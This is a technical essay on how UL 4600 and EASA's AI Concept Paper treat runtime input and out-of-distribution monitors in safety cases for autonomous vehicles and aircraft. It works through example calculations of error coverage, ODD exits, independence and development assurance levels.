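UL 4600 allows a manufacturer to base part of a safety claim on a runtime input monitor if the safety case shows that the monitor reduces risk by as much as the manufacturer claims. This follows from the standard's definition of "safe", which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises as an acceptable risk for the whole product after mitigation, on terms set out in the safety case. A monitor is a form of mitigation, so its effect on risk counts. Philip Koopman was the standard's lead technical contributor.

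ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the AI system inside a vehicle, whereas UL 4600 deals with the "item", which is the vehicle plus any infrastructure, services and support processes its safety relies on. If the operator of the driverless car relies on a weather service to keep its fleet in the depot on snowy days, that service is part of the item and the safety case has to cover it.

### Prompts, grades and exclusions

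Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are conditions, hazards and pitfalls that developers have to consider. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Developers could easily forget to test for the treads, which a camera-based detector could easily miss.

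Koopman and Widen give an example of a graded prompt. Prompt 6.1.1.3.a, which is highly recommended, concerns adding up the risks of the whole item. If pᵢ is the probability of a loss event and sᵢ its severity, the total is

R = Σᵢ pᵢ·sᵢ

A team that checks each hazard separately might find every one acceptable even though the total risk is not. The total matters for a monitor because it reduces the risk from one hazard and increases the risk from another. Suppose that, per million encounters with pedestrians, a monitor prevents nine dangerous misses and causes 1,000 needless stops. The total risk falls only if the average needless stop causes less than 0.9 per cent of the harm expected from a dangerous miss. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, so a minor rear-end collision after a needless stop belongs in the total even if nobody is hurt.

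The scope statement of the third edition, UL (2023), requires a team to consider every prompt and to argue that the risk is acceptable despite any prompt that causes difficulties, but it does not require the vehicle to deliver full service in every situation. Topics that do not apply to a vehicle can be left out, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A team can also exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. Before dropping a prompt, a manufacturer should check the rules for each grade of prompt in the standard's text, which anyone who registers with UL can view online for free.

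The lists are not exhaustive, and UL expects design teams to add items relevant to their own vehicle and ODD. The man carrying a mattress may not appear in any list, but a manufacturer that knows its detector has trouble with half-hidden people still has to address that case.

### Departure from the ODD

In UL's example of an exclusion, a manufacturer excludes snow from the ODD, but unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so snow remains part of the safety case. The manufacturer argues that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane in the snow. It then argues, with evidence, that snow is so rare in the area that the added risk of occasional in-lane stops is acceptable.

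The example does not specify how the vehicle recognises the snow, but the argument depends on it doing so. The vehicle could use a range check on a sensor reading, an anomaly monitor or a message from the weather service. In UL's other example, the manufacturer argues that maps and geofencing will exclude all unpaved roads without lane markings, and that this includes quickly identifying roads that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving. Fast map updates might be enough to identify those roads, so an exclusion does not always require an onboard monitor.

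Koopman and Widen explain why ODD enforcement belongs in a safety standard. Traditional safety arguments often relied on people to respect a system's limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless vehicle must itself refuse to start a trip outside the ODD and respond safely if conditions suddenly force it out. They cite an investigation of one driving automation system that had at least 14 crashes with emergency response vehicles, causing 15 injuries and one death. They link the crashes to a lack of ODD enforcement combined with poor checks on the driver's attention. Because the system had a human supervisor, the case is only indirect evidence about driverless cars, but a driverless car without ODD enforcement would have no one to step in.

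Edge Case Research developed UL 4600 with UL. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), from that company, list ODD violations among the off-nominal conditions in a safety case's scope. A monitor that recognises fog or snow therefore has a clear role under the standard. Its requirement comes from a limit the manufacturer has chosen, and testers can check the monitor against measured visibility or snowfall.

### Unrecognised objects, uncertainty and faults

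An unfamiliar object inside the ODD is harder, because the manufacturer has promised that the car can handle it. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 contain claims about sensing, perception and machine learning that the manufacturer must support with arguments and evidence. To support the claim in section 8.4.1 that perception performs acceptably, the manufacturer must provide at least a false negative rate (for missed objects) and a false positive rate (for detected objects that do not exist), and may add "other relevant metrics".

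Most of the voting draft, UL (2019), is identical to the first edition. UL revised the section 8 requirements for sensors and object tracking in the second edition (2022), so a manufacturer should check details from the draft against the current text.

The required rates apply to the detector with or without a monitor, and a monitor lowers only the rate of unflagged misses. A manufacturer that wants credit for the monitor would therefore report the detector's miss rate, the share of dangerous misses that the monitor flags in time (its error coverage), and the monitor's false alarm rate. Error coverage would fit under the draft's "other relevant metrics", which permits but does not require it.

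UL's scope statement covers operation with inaccurate, incomplete or misleading sensor data. If glare hides half of a crossing, the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case why the car remains acceptably safe. The explanation could rely on an uncertainty monitor that slows the car, or on a radar that glare does not affect. UL describes the standard as technology neutral, so the choice is up to the manufacturer.

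The scope also covers the effects of biased or incomplete data, including machine learning training and test data, and therefore a learned monitor's own training data. It covers hardware and software defects too. For these defects, the manufacturer can use its ISO 26262 work, because UL 4600 lets a safety case count the risk reduction from conforming to other standards. That work helps show that the monitor calculates correctly, but not that its error coverage is adequate.

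A common response to a flag is to ask a remote operator to take over, but UL 4600 puts safety credit for a human's contribution to the driving task outside its scope. The standard covers whether the car makes the request properly, but provides no way to credit the operator's skill. It also covers the timing of a handover. In one of UL's examples, a vehicle should give a qualified driver ten seconds' warning, and a transfer without the full ten seconds is in scope. At 50 kilometres an hour the car travels about 139 metres in that time, so a monitor that recognises a problem only 80 metres ahead flags it too late to give the full warning.

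### A fragment of the safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with machine-learning components. In their notation, a claim states a property of the system, evidence supplies facts, and an argument explains why the facts support the claim. A side claim justifies the step from several sub-claims to the claim above them. The driverless car's argument for its pedestrian detector and OOD monitor might look like this in that notation, with invented figures:

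| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Within the ODD, the car responds dangerously late or not at all in at most one pedestrian encounter per million |
| Sub-claim A: detector | The detector alone makes at most ten dangerous misses per million encounters |
| Sub-claim B: monitor | The monitor flags at least 93 per cent of these misses in time |
| Sub-claim C: reaction | After a timely flag, the car avoids harm in at least 97 per cent of cases, and needless reactions add an acceptable risk |
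| Side claim | The three figures describe the same kinds of misses, so multiplying them is legitimate |
| Evidence | Road tests of the detector, 200 recorded misses of which the monitor flagged 186, and track tests of the reaction |
| Strongest counter-argument | The recorded misses look stranger than the misses that occur on real streets |

With m and c as before, and k for the share of timely flags after which the car avoids harm, the remaining rate is

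r = m(1 − c·k) = 10 × (1 − 0.93 × 0.97) ≈ 0.98

per million encounters, just inside the target. The top claim cannot stand without the monitor, because sub-claim A alone leaves ten misses per million.

The counter-argument is serious because dangerous misses are rare. At ten per million encounters, the team would need about 20 million encounters on the road to collect 200 misses. It will probably stage or simulate most of them, and people who stage difficult scenes tend to choose mattresses, costumes and odd vehicles. Suppose that 160 of the 200 recorded misses come from such scenes and the monitor flags 158 of them. The other 40 come from ordinary driving, and the monitor flags 28. The monitor then flags 186 of the 200 misses, which is the 93 per cent in sub-claim B.

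On real streets, the proportions could be the other way round, with only one miss in five involving something visibly strange. The monitor's coverage would then be

c = 0.2 × (158/160) + 0.8 × (28/40) ≈ 0.76

and the remaining rate would be about 2.7 per million, well above the target. None of the individual test results has to be wrong for this to happen.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log of real misses showing 76 per cent coverage. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The unusual mix of test scenes is an example of the second kind, and the developer has to answer it even if no one has yet measured the coverage on real streets.

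The most direct answer would be to collect more misses from ordinary driving, for example by comparing the detector's output with laser measurements after each trip. If these confirmed the lower coverage, the developer could claim 76 per cent and improve the detector until it made fewer than four dangerous misses per million. The developer could also add a radar channel that brakes the car without the camera. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that narrowing the ODD or changing the sensors, for example, can require restructuring the safety argument, so adding a radar would involve more than updating a number in the argument.

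### Conditions on the monitor's credit

According to UL, UL 4600 does not set performance criteria, pass/fail limits or acceptable risk levels. It therefore sets no minimum error coverage, and the safety case has to establish how good the monitor must be. The manufacturer has to resolve doubts about independence from the detector, known failure modes and coverage in the safety case before it can claim credit for the monitor.

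Independence should be examined under the side claim. A dirty camera lens may cause the detector to miss a pedestrian in the same frames in which the monitor receives a blurred image. This shared cause is harmless if the monitor reliably flags blur, but dangerous if it learned to accept blurred images as normal. The 93 per cent figure includes the effects of shared causes that occurred in the tests, but not of those the tests left out, so the developer has to search for the missing ones separately.

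Known failure modes affect the wording of sub-claim B. The monitor largely misses confident errors on familiar-looking scenes, such as the one with the woman in the grey coat. A manufacturer could restrict the sub-claim to unfamiliar scenes, but these misses would then count in full towards the car's risk. If it keeps the broad wording, the test set must include such misses in realistic proportions.

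Bloomfield and colleagues' monitor template suggests another way to divide the work, using an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. It also includes recovery actions and a side claim to justify how the guards combine. In the driverless car, the environmental guard could check the ODD limits, the health guard could look for a failing camera, and the behaviour guard could compare the planned speed with the clear distance on the radar. Each guard has a narrower job than "flag the detector's mistakes", so its coverage is easier to argue. Only the behaviour guard has a good chance of helping the woman in the grey coat, because it relies on the radar and not on whether the image looks unusual.

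Evidence for sub-claim B should come from testing the monitor and detector together. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) places a learned monitor in a safety assurance case for a scenario in which a car has stopped ahead. The monitor uses fuzzy logic, which treats conditions as matters of degree. One test penalises the pair when the detector makes an error that the monitor misses. Another checks whether the monitor intervenes only when a misperception is hazardous in that scenario. These tests are close to what the pedestrian case needs, but a stopped car is large and familiar, so good results there would transfer poorly to half-hidden pedestrians.

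### The reaction can cause harm too

Sub-claim C is harder to defend than it may look, because stopping a car is not always safe. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later reported 74. Such interference often involves a vehicle that immobilises itself because it cannot handle a situation safely. No one definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but blocking a fire engine increases the risk to people who have nothing to do with the robotaxi.

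In a more serious case, a robotaxi braked hard and struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A runtime monitor that triggers a standard "stop and pull over" routine could cause the same outcome. The monitor's response therefore needs its own hazard analysis, and in some situations the car should stay where it is.

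Reactions can also cluster. If fog exceeds the monitor's limit across a city, hundreds of cars may stop within minutes of each other, even though the average number of stops per car is low. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding that the operator's side attributed to an overloaded mobile network near a concert. The street where the cars were stranded was not part of the concert. In UL's snow example, a manufacturer would have to account for many simultaneous in-lane stops as well as the rarity of snow.

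*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* sets out this part of the argument for automated trucks driving between freight hubs. Its top claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. According to the paper, some exits are inevitable on open roads, so the truck must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. Some sub-claims are deliberately left undeveloped so that each project can complete them for its own vehicle. For the driverless car, the monitor would support the claim that the car detects an exit, but separate tests would have to support the claim that it stops safely.

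### Can a good argument hide a weak monitor?

A manufacturer could address every relevant prompt, write a persuasive account of its OOD monitor, and still have a monitor that misses half of the dangerous errors. UL 4600 sets no minimum coverage that would expose this gap. Koopman writes in his FAQ that the independent assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability, while experts on the development team assess the technical substance. Koopman and Widen observe that the definition of "safe" gives latitude to the people who write the safety case.

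Koopman replies that companies are free to choose their design but must follow the standard's rules when they explain why the vehicle is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," he told Mobility Engineering Technology. "We're standardizing the safety case." He also sees the lists as protection against forgetting something important. He says the rate of losses should be acceptably low but will not be zero.

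This approach works well against omissions. A manufacturer that never considered unexpected snow is less likely to overlook it after working through the prompts, and one that needs a false negative rate cannot rely only on a description of its monitor. The approach works less well when the manufacturer has considered everything but overestimated one number. In the pedestrian fragment, every box could be complete and every reference traceable even if the 93 per cent came from an unrepresentative test set. A reviewer would need to understand both the monitor and the streets where the car will drive to catch that error. Field data can help later, since safety performance indicators, as Fratrik and Nneji describe them, are used to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true.

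The definition in UL 4600 requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. In formal logic, a valid argument can have false premises, although UL presumably means something broader. In slides on autonomous vehicle safety, Koopman (2024) instead calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and sound argument", which in the logical sense must also have true premises. By that standard, the fragment fails if real coverage is 76 per cent, however carefully the manufacturer has written it.

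*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes combining UL 4600 with the firmer criteria of ISO 5083, a document on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600 provides the claim-based structure, which extends to infrastructure and processes, while ISO 5083 provides risk criteria, validation metrics, layered verification and monitoring after deployment. For the pedestrian fragment, the manufacturer could take the top claim's target from agreed risk criteria and use the validation metrics to test whether the monitor's coverage meets it. This makes a vague claim such as "the monitor improves safety" harder to defend, although the manufacturer still has to find test scenes that resemble the streets where its vehicles drive.

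*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) concerns confidence in a safety argument after the system has entered service. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A manufacturer with few real misses on record could begin with high uncertainty about sub-claim B and revise it as the fleet gathers data. If disbelief grew, the manufacturer could slow the cars near crossings before the total risk exceeded its target. To do so, it would need a radar, a laser or people reviewing the recordings to find misses that neither the detector nor the monitor had caught.

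## EASA: monitoring as an expected capability and as a remedy for residual risk

EASA expects applicants to build monitoring into aircraft systems that use machine learning, but adding a monitor does not allow them to develop the network less rigorously. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (2024) covers monitors in the safety assessment, the explainability objectives and the part on safety risk mitigation. Input monitors have their clearest role in the safety assessment, where EASA wants the system to recognise inputs outside the conditions it was designed for.

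Safety credit can mean a lower calculated risk or a lower required level of assurance. EASA explains that aviation safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failures and assign no failure rate to software. Software developers instead follow a more rigorous process when an error could have more severe consequences. For the runway detector, a monitor might reduce the calculated probability that the crew receives a wrong runway position, or it might justify a less rigorous process for the network. EASA does not rule out the lower probability, since it accepts that a model's uncertainty estimates may feed monitoring functions that contribute to the safety case. For now, it does not allow a less rigorous process within an AI/ML constituent.

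The Concept Paper consists of numbered objectives and "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), which are ways applicants could meet them. EASA calls the objectives a first usable set rather than definitive guidance, but it can refer to them in an individual certification project. The objectives are meant to ensure that a system with machine learning carries no more risk than an equivalent traditional one.

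### Inputs outside the ODD or the OD

Objective SA-01 calls for a safety assessment of every AI-based system. One of its means of compliance, MOC-SA-01-3, concerns inputs that fall outside the ODD of the AI/ML constituent or outside the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. EASA mentions sensor failures and changes in operating conditions as possible causes.

Suppose the runway system's OD includes visibility down to three kilometres, but the developers trained and tested the network only on images with at least five. Images from an approach in four kilometres of visibility are outside the ODD but inside the OD. The constituent still has to deliver its intended behaviour, perhaps by having conventional software calculate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and an airport map. If visibility drops to two kilometres, the approach is also outside the OD, and the system can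 no longer perform its function. EASA then expects monitoring combined with alerts and procedures, such as a warning after which the crew breaks off the approach.

The monitor therefore has to indicate which boundary the aircraft has crossed, which a visibility sensor can do directly. A high anomaly score shows only that an image is unusual, and images at both two and four kilometres of visibility would be unusual for this network. A team that relies on a single anomaly score would have to treat every flag as an exit from the OD, so the crew would break off approaches that the conventional software could have supported.

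MOC-SA-01-3 lists three means: detection, functions for inputs outside the ODD, and functions for inputs outside the OD. EASA expects "these means or a combination of them" to be necessary. Applicants therefore have some choice, but a system can hardly activate a function for out-of-ODD inputs without first detecting those inputs. EASA considers boundary monitoring potentially simple for sensors that produce a few values. It expects monitoring to be much harder for images and video, and suggests that applicants consider an "out of distribution (OoD) discriminator". It does not specify how many out-of-ODD inputs the discriminator has to detect.

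The benefit of such a monitor has an upper limit. Let q be the share of approaches on which the inputs leave the ODD, and let p(in) and p(out) be the probabilities of a dangerously wrong runway position inside and outside the ODD. If the monitor flags a share d of the out-of-ODD approaches in time, and the crew handles every flag safely, the remaining probability per approach is

P = (1 − q)·p(in) + q·(1 − d)·p(out)

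With invented values of q = 0.001, p(in) = 0.0001 and p(out) = 0.5, the system without a monitor gives a dangerous position on about 6 in 10,000 approaches. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of the exits from the ODD reduces this to about 1.5 in 10,000, and a perfect one reduces it to about 1 in 10,000. The remaining errors occur inside the ODD, where a boundary monitor does not flag them. If the safety assessment permits only one dangerous position in 100,000 approaches, the applicant has to improve the network or add another safeguard, even with a perfect boundary monitor.

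### Where the OOD discriminator comes from

For the discriminator, EASA cites a 2020 report that it wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software based on machine learning. The report came out of a ten-month joint project on neural networks in safety-critical aviation, which used a visual landing guidance system as its example. EASA has partially applied the Concept Paper's guidance to the paper's use cases, which include the same landing system.

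The sequel, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), examines monitoring in more depth and explains why it belongs in the argument. Ensuring that inputs fit the distribution identified during development is "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. The guarantee is statistical. Suppose engineers measure an average error of 1 per cent on the development images and calculate that the average on new images will be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. They can then guarantee an average error of no more than 1.5 per cent, but only for new images from the same distribution. If the aircraft flies to an airport where snow covers the runway markings and the development images contained no snow, the guarantee does not apply, and the error could be 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

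In this argument, the monitor checks the assumption that the 1.5 per cent error still applies, and it can warn the crew when it no longer does. The monitor does not reduce the error itself. A manufacturer that wants to claim a lower error inside the ODD because of the monitor has to produce separate evidence that the monitor catches such errors.

The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The safety assessment chapter of its report covers OOD detection, the assurance level of the neural network, the combination of the network with conventional tracking, and uncertainty estimation. Tracking is relevant to monitors because a conventional program can compare successive positions and reject a jump that no aircraft could make. Cima and colleagues, who include staff from both the regulator and a company that hopes to certify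 such products, state in a disclaimer that the report creates no expectations about future approvals. An applicant can draw methods from it but cannot cite it as proof that EASA has accepted an OOD discriminator.

### The ability to monitor and record

Explainability, as EASA uses the term here, is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators as well as pilots. They need to know whether the system was operating under the conditions for which its developers had demonstrated performance. Five objectives in this part of the Concept Paper concern monitoring, and the examples in the right-hand column apply them to the runway detector.

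| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Possible solution for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the constituent's output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | Several networks locate the runway corners, and the system reports how far their answers spread |
| EXP-05 | The ability to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in range and in distribution | Range checks on distance and approach angle, plus a feature-distance score for each image |
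| EXP-06 | The ability to monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries | A comparison of the outlined runway with the dimensions on the airport map |
| EXP-07 | The ability to monitor whether the confidence from EXP-04 stays at the specified level | A flag when the corner positions spread by more than five pixels |
| EXP-08 | Inclusion of the monitoring results in the recorded data | Storage of scores and flags for analysis after the flight |

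An input monitor addresses EXP-05, but the words "range and distribution" in that objective require more than checking each image separately. A single image can lie outside a range, whereas a distribution describes many images together. Suppose the network misplaces the runway in 1 per cent of images when the sun is high and in 5 per cent when it is low. If the developers expected low sun in one image in ten, they would expect an average error rate of 1.4 per cent. An airline that flies mostly to northern airports in winter might have low sun in six images in ten, which raises the average to 3.4 per cent. Every one of these images is within the permitted range of sun angles, so a monitor that scores images separately should flag none of them. The applicant therefore also needs to compare the images from weeks or months of flights with the expected distribution.

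Output monitoring under EXP-06 can detect errors that an input monitor misses. If the network outlines a parallel taxiway in clear weather, nothing about the image itself is unusual. But a runway 45 metres wide seen from 1,500 metres away, through a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, should appear about

2,000 × 45 / 1,500 = 60

pixels wide. A taxiway 23 metres wide would appear about 31 pixels wide. Conventional software can detect this difference if it obtains the distance from satellite navigation and the width from the map. The check would not help at an airport where a parallel runway has the same width as the correct one.

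None of the five objectives specifies what should happen after a flag. EASA says that monitoring results may contribute to the explanations given to the crew in operation, and wants those explanations to include the confidence level "as needed". So a system that records every flag but displays none could arguably provide the input monitoring in EXP-05 and the recording in EXP-08. The records would help engineers find gaps in the ODD, and EASA also expects applicants to use operational data in a continuing safety assessment after approval. But the records would not help the crew on the approach where the flag occurred, so the applicant could not claim a lower risk for that approach.

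### When the objectives apply

EASA adjusts its objectives to a system's AI level and criticality, meaning how severe the effects of its failures could be. The AI level depends on what the system contributes and how much authority the human keeps. A runway detector that only displays the runway's position would be Level 1A. It would be Level 1B if it helped the pilot decide whether to land, and Level 2A if it made that decision and carried it out while the pilot could still override it. EASA assigns each system one fixed level, based on its most advanced capability.

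The safety assessment under SA-01, including the question of inputs outside the ODD, applies to AI-based systems at every level. EASA also anticipates that the part on explainability, including the monitoring objectives, will be necessary at every level, and expects what applicants have to do to vary mostly with criticality. The runway detector would therefore need an input monitor at Level 1A as well as at Level 2A.

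The AI level has more influence on safety risk mitigation. Every applicant first determines under Objective SRM-01 whether an additional layer of protection is necessary, and provides one under Objective SRM-02 only if it is. EASA considers the layer more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels and for constituents that play a larger part in critical functions. It also considers relevant in-service experience, which a new runway detector will not have.

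An automatic reaction to the monitor may affect the AI level. A detector that only shows a warning remains at Level 1A because the crew decides what to do. If the AI-based system responds to the warning by automatically breaking off the approach, it may be at Level 2A, since EASA gives an automatic choice between landing and going around as an example of that level. Functions in separate systems without machine learning do not count in the classification, so the level could depend on where the designers put the monitor and its reaction. They should settle the classification before arguing that the automatic reaction makes the system safer, because a higher level could bring additional objectives.

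### A traditional backup for the residual risk

EASA recognises that the workings of an AI model may remain partly unexplained (the "AI black box") and that an applicant may be unable to fully meet every explainability and learning assurance objective. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work of showing that the developers collected suitable data, trained the model properly and tested it adequately. If some of this evidence is incomplete, EASA allows the applicant to address the remaining risk with an additional safeguard, under what it calls safety risk mitigation.

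In MOC SRM-02, EASA suggests monitoring the output of the AI/ML constituent, passivating the AI-based system when something is wrong, and recovering through a traditional backup. Passivating a system means making its output harmless, for instance by removing the runway symbol from the display and disconnecting the detector from the autopilot. The crew would then continue with conventional landing aids or break off the approach. EASA also mentions letting the user switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them.

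An output monitor could compare the network's runway position with one from satellite navigation and the airport map. If the satellite position is accurate to ten metres, the engineers might set the alarm at a difference of 30 metres to avoid constant false alarms. The monitor would then detect that the network had chosen a taxiway 150 metres away, but it would miss an error of 25 metres, which is enough to guide an aircraft past the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The applicant could claim credit for the monitor against large errors but would need other evidence for small ones.

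MOC SRM-02 does not list input monitors among its means. The list is open, since EASA writes that the means on it "may be used", so an applicant could propose an input monitor that activates the same backup. That proposal would be harder to defend, because this layer is meant to make unintended or unexplainable outputs as unlikely as practicable, and an input monitor detects such outputs only when they coincide with unusual inputs. The comparison with satellite navigation does not depend on why the network went wrong.

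EASA accepts this kind of mitigation only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics-based assessment. An applicant who has not analysed what happens when fog pushes the inputs outside the ODD therefore cannot use a backup as a substitute for that analysis. The backup may well be the right response to fog, but the applicant first has to show this through the analysis.

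### Independence

The usefulness of a safeguard depends on whether it fails at the same time as the thing it guards. Under MOC-SA-01-9, applicants who duplicate a function to make it more reliable should take particular care that they obtain the expected improvement, for example by checking that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. If two runway detectors each fail on a share p of the images and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail together on a share

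P(both) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and no correlation, this happens on one image in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises the rate to about one in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same images could easily be this correlated, because low sun or worn markings would make the same images difficult for both.

The same reasoning applies to a detector and its monitor, although a monitor does not duplicate the detector's function. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of unusual images overall might miss half of those that mislead the detector, because it relies on the detector's own features. The 5 per cent figure would then be correct but would make the system seem safer than it is.

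For safety risk mitigation, EASA asks applicants to evaluate the mitigation as part of the safety assessment and, if necessary, to set safety requirements for it, which may include independence from the AI/ML constituent. As in the car, a feature-distance monitor shares too much with the network to meet a strict independence requirement, and an autoencoder would usually share at least the camera. The comparison with satellite navigation uses neither the network's camera nor its training images, and the monitoring function would keep working if the network's computer failed.

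### Assurance levels and learned monitors

Airborne equipment has development assurance levels from A to E, with A for the most severe consequences. MOC-SA-01-1 lets applicants allocate these levels by adapting the established aviation standards, with two limits. EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no items at level A or B, and it does not want the level reduced for any item within a constituent. Equivalent limits apply to the separate level schemes for air traffic management. EASA's reasons include its limited operational experience with the guidance and the lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at high criticality. It intends to revisit the limits once it has more experience.

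The ban on reductions affects input monitors. Suppose the safety assessment assigns level C to the constituent that finds the runway. The developers add an OOD monitor inside this constituent and propose to develop the network to level D, arguing that the monitor will catch the network's mistakes. Under ISO 26262, a comparable proposal for a car could be argued for if the two elements were independent enough. EASA rules it out within an AI/ML constituent, so the network stays at level C however well the monitor works.

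Designers who want a highly assured conventional monitor have a good reason to keep it outside the AI/ML constituent. The limits on items inside AI/ML constituents do not apply to a conventional monitor outside, such as the comparison with satellite navigation, so the team could develop it to level A or B if the system needed that. If the same program ran inside the constituent as part of its post-processing, the constituent would contain a level A or B item, which EASA will not initially accept on the wording of MOC-SA-01-1.

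A monitor that is itself a neural network is subject to these limits wherever the team places it. If the team places an autoencoder outside the runway detector's constituent, it becomes part of another AI/ML constituent and remains limited to level C or below. EASA allows different constituents to have different levels, so a safety analysis could in principle assign level C to the autoencoder and level D to the runway network. The team would have to justify this for the system as a whole and show that the two networks do not fail on the same images, because placing them in separate constituents would not be enough.

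The learned monitor also needs learning assurance, including an ODD, suitable training data and performance metrics. If the autoencoder has never received images from a camera with a cracked lens, its score for such images may be meaningless. Taken literally, EXP-05 would call for a check on the autoencoder's inputs, and if that check were learned, it would need another check. A practical way to end this chain is a conventional final check, such as a program that tests brightness and dead pixels before an image reaches either network. An applicant with a limited budget may do better with a conventional output monitor, which avoids the problem.

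### Where lack of knowledge belongs

EASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or imprecise labels. If labellers typically misplace the runway corners by two pixels, the error is 1.5 metres at a distance of 1,500 metres with the camera described above. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, either because the training data do not adequately cover the ODD or because the ODD is incompletely defined. Additional suitable data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty will always remain.

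Under MOC-SA-01-4, the applicant lists the sources of uncertainty and classifies each as aleatory or epistemic. Under MOC-SA-01-5, the applicant minimises aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, assesses its effects on the system and allows for them conservatively in any calculation. For epistemic uncertainty, EASA refers the applicant to the learning assurance objectives.

This division is surprising because engineers usually install OOD monitors to deal with lack of knowledge during operation. Suppose rubber from aircraft tyres has almost covered the markings at the start of a runway, and the training set contains no such image. The width, lighting and visibility are all within the ODD, which does not mention rubber deposits. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic by EASA's definition, so the developers should have found the gap before approval and either collected images or changed the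 ODD. If they overlooked it, an OOD monitor might still flag the image during operation.

EASA has good reason to demand the work in development, because a developer who could leave every gap to the monitor would have little incentive to look for gaps, and would end up depending on the monitor in the situations about which least is known. But nobody can yet demonstrate complete coverage for a camera. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the ODD into small cells to measure the density of the data. If six parameters, such as distance, approach angle and sun elevation, are each split into ten intervals, the runway detector's ODD has a million cells. Nine parameters give a billion cells, and may still not include rubber deposits on the runway.

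The task is harder because the data must be both complete, covering the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative, following their expected distribution. A data set that reflects ordinary flying contains few images of rare combinations, while one that covers every combination equally contains far too many. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process in the literature that satisfies both requirements. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives no further guidance on how to specify the OD and ODD, so developers must partly define the boundaries themselves.

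Deriving the ODD from data can bring the boundary and the monitor closer together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a deterministic method based on kernels, which are functions that measure how close a new point is to recorded ones. The resulting description can also serve as a monitor that warns when the system approaches or crosses its boundary. For the runway detector, the method could reveal combinations of conditions that are individually permitted but never occur together in the data. It would not reveal the rubber deposits unless the developers had included a variable that reflected them. It could also shrink the ODD to the conditions the developers recorded, and the crew would then receive alerts in rare conditions that the network could handle.

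The objectives suggest two ways an applicant could argue for an OOD monitor. For inputs outside the ODD, the monitor is among the expected means in MOC-SA-01-3. For gaps inside the ODD, the applicant first has to do the learning assurance work, and can then offer monitoring as mitigation for whatever remains incomplete. EASA names output monitoring for this second case, so the applicant would need a persuasive link between unusual images and wrong outputs. In the rubber example, an OOD monitor would be a sensible extra precaution, but the comparison with satellite navigation would be a better basis for credit.

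### From the Concept Paper to rules

EASA is now turning this material into regulation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, states that the work builds on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. It divides the work into first a general framework and general means of compliance and guidance, then adaptations of the rules for individual areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 of November 2025 contains the general part. The rules that EASA intends to amend include those on initial airworthiness, under which a manufacturer would certify an aircraft with a runway detector.

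The scope of the proposal largely follows Issue 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems based on supervised or unsupervised learning, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to follow later. In Issue 2, the monitoring objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 belong to AI assurance, so an applicant should look for their successors there. Safety risk mitigation was a separate part of Issue 2, so an applicant should check separately where it fits in the new framework.

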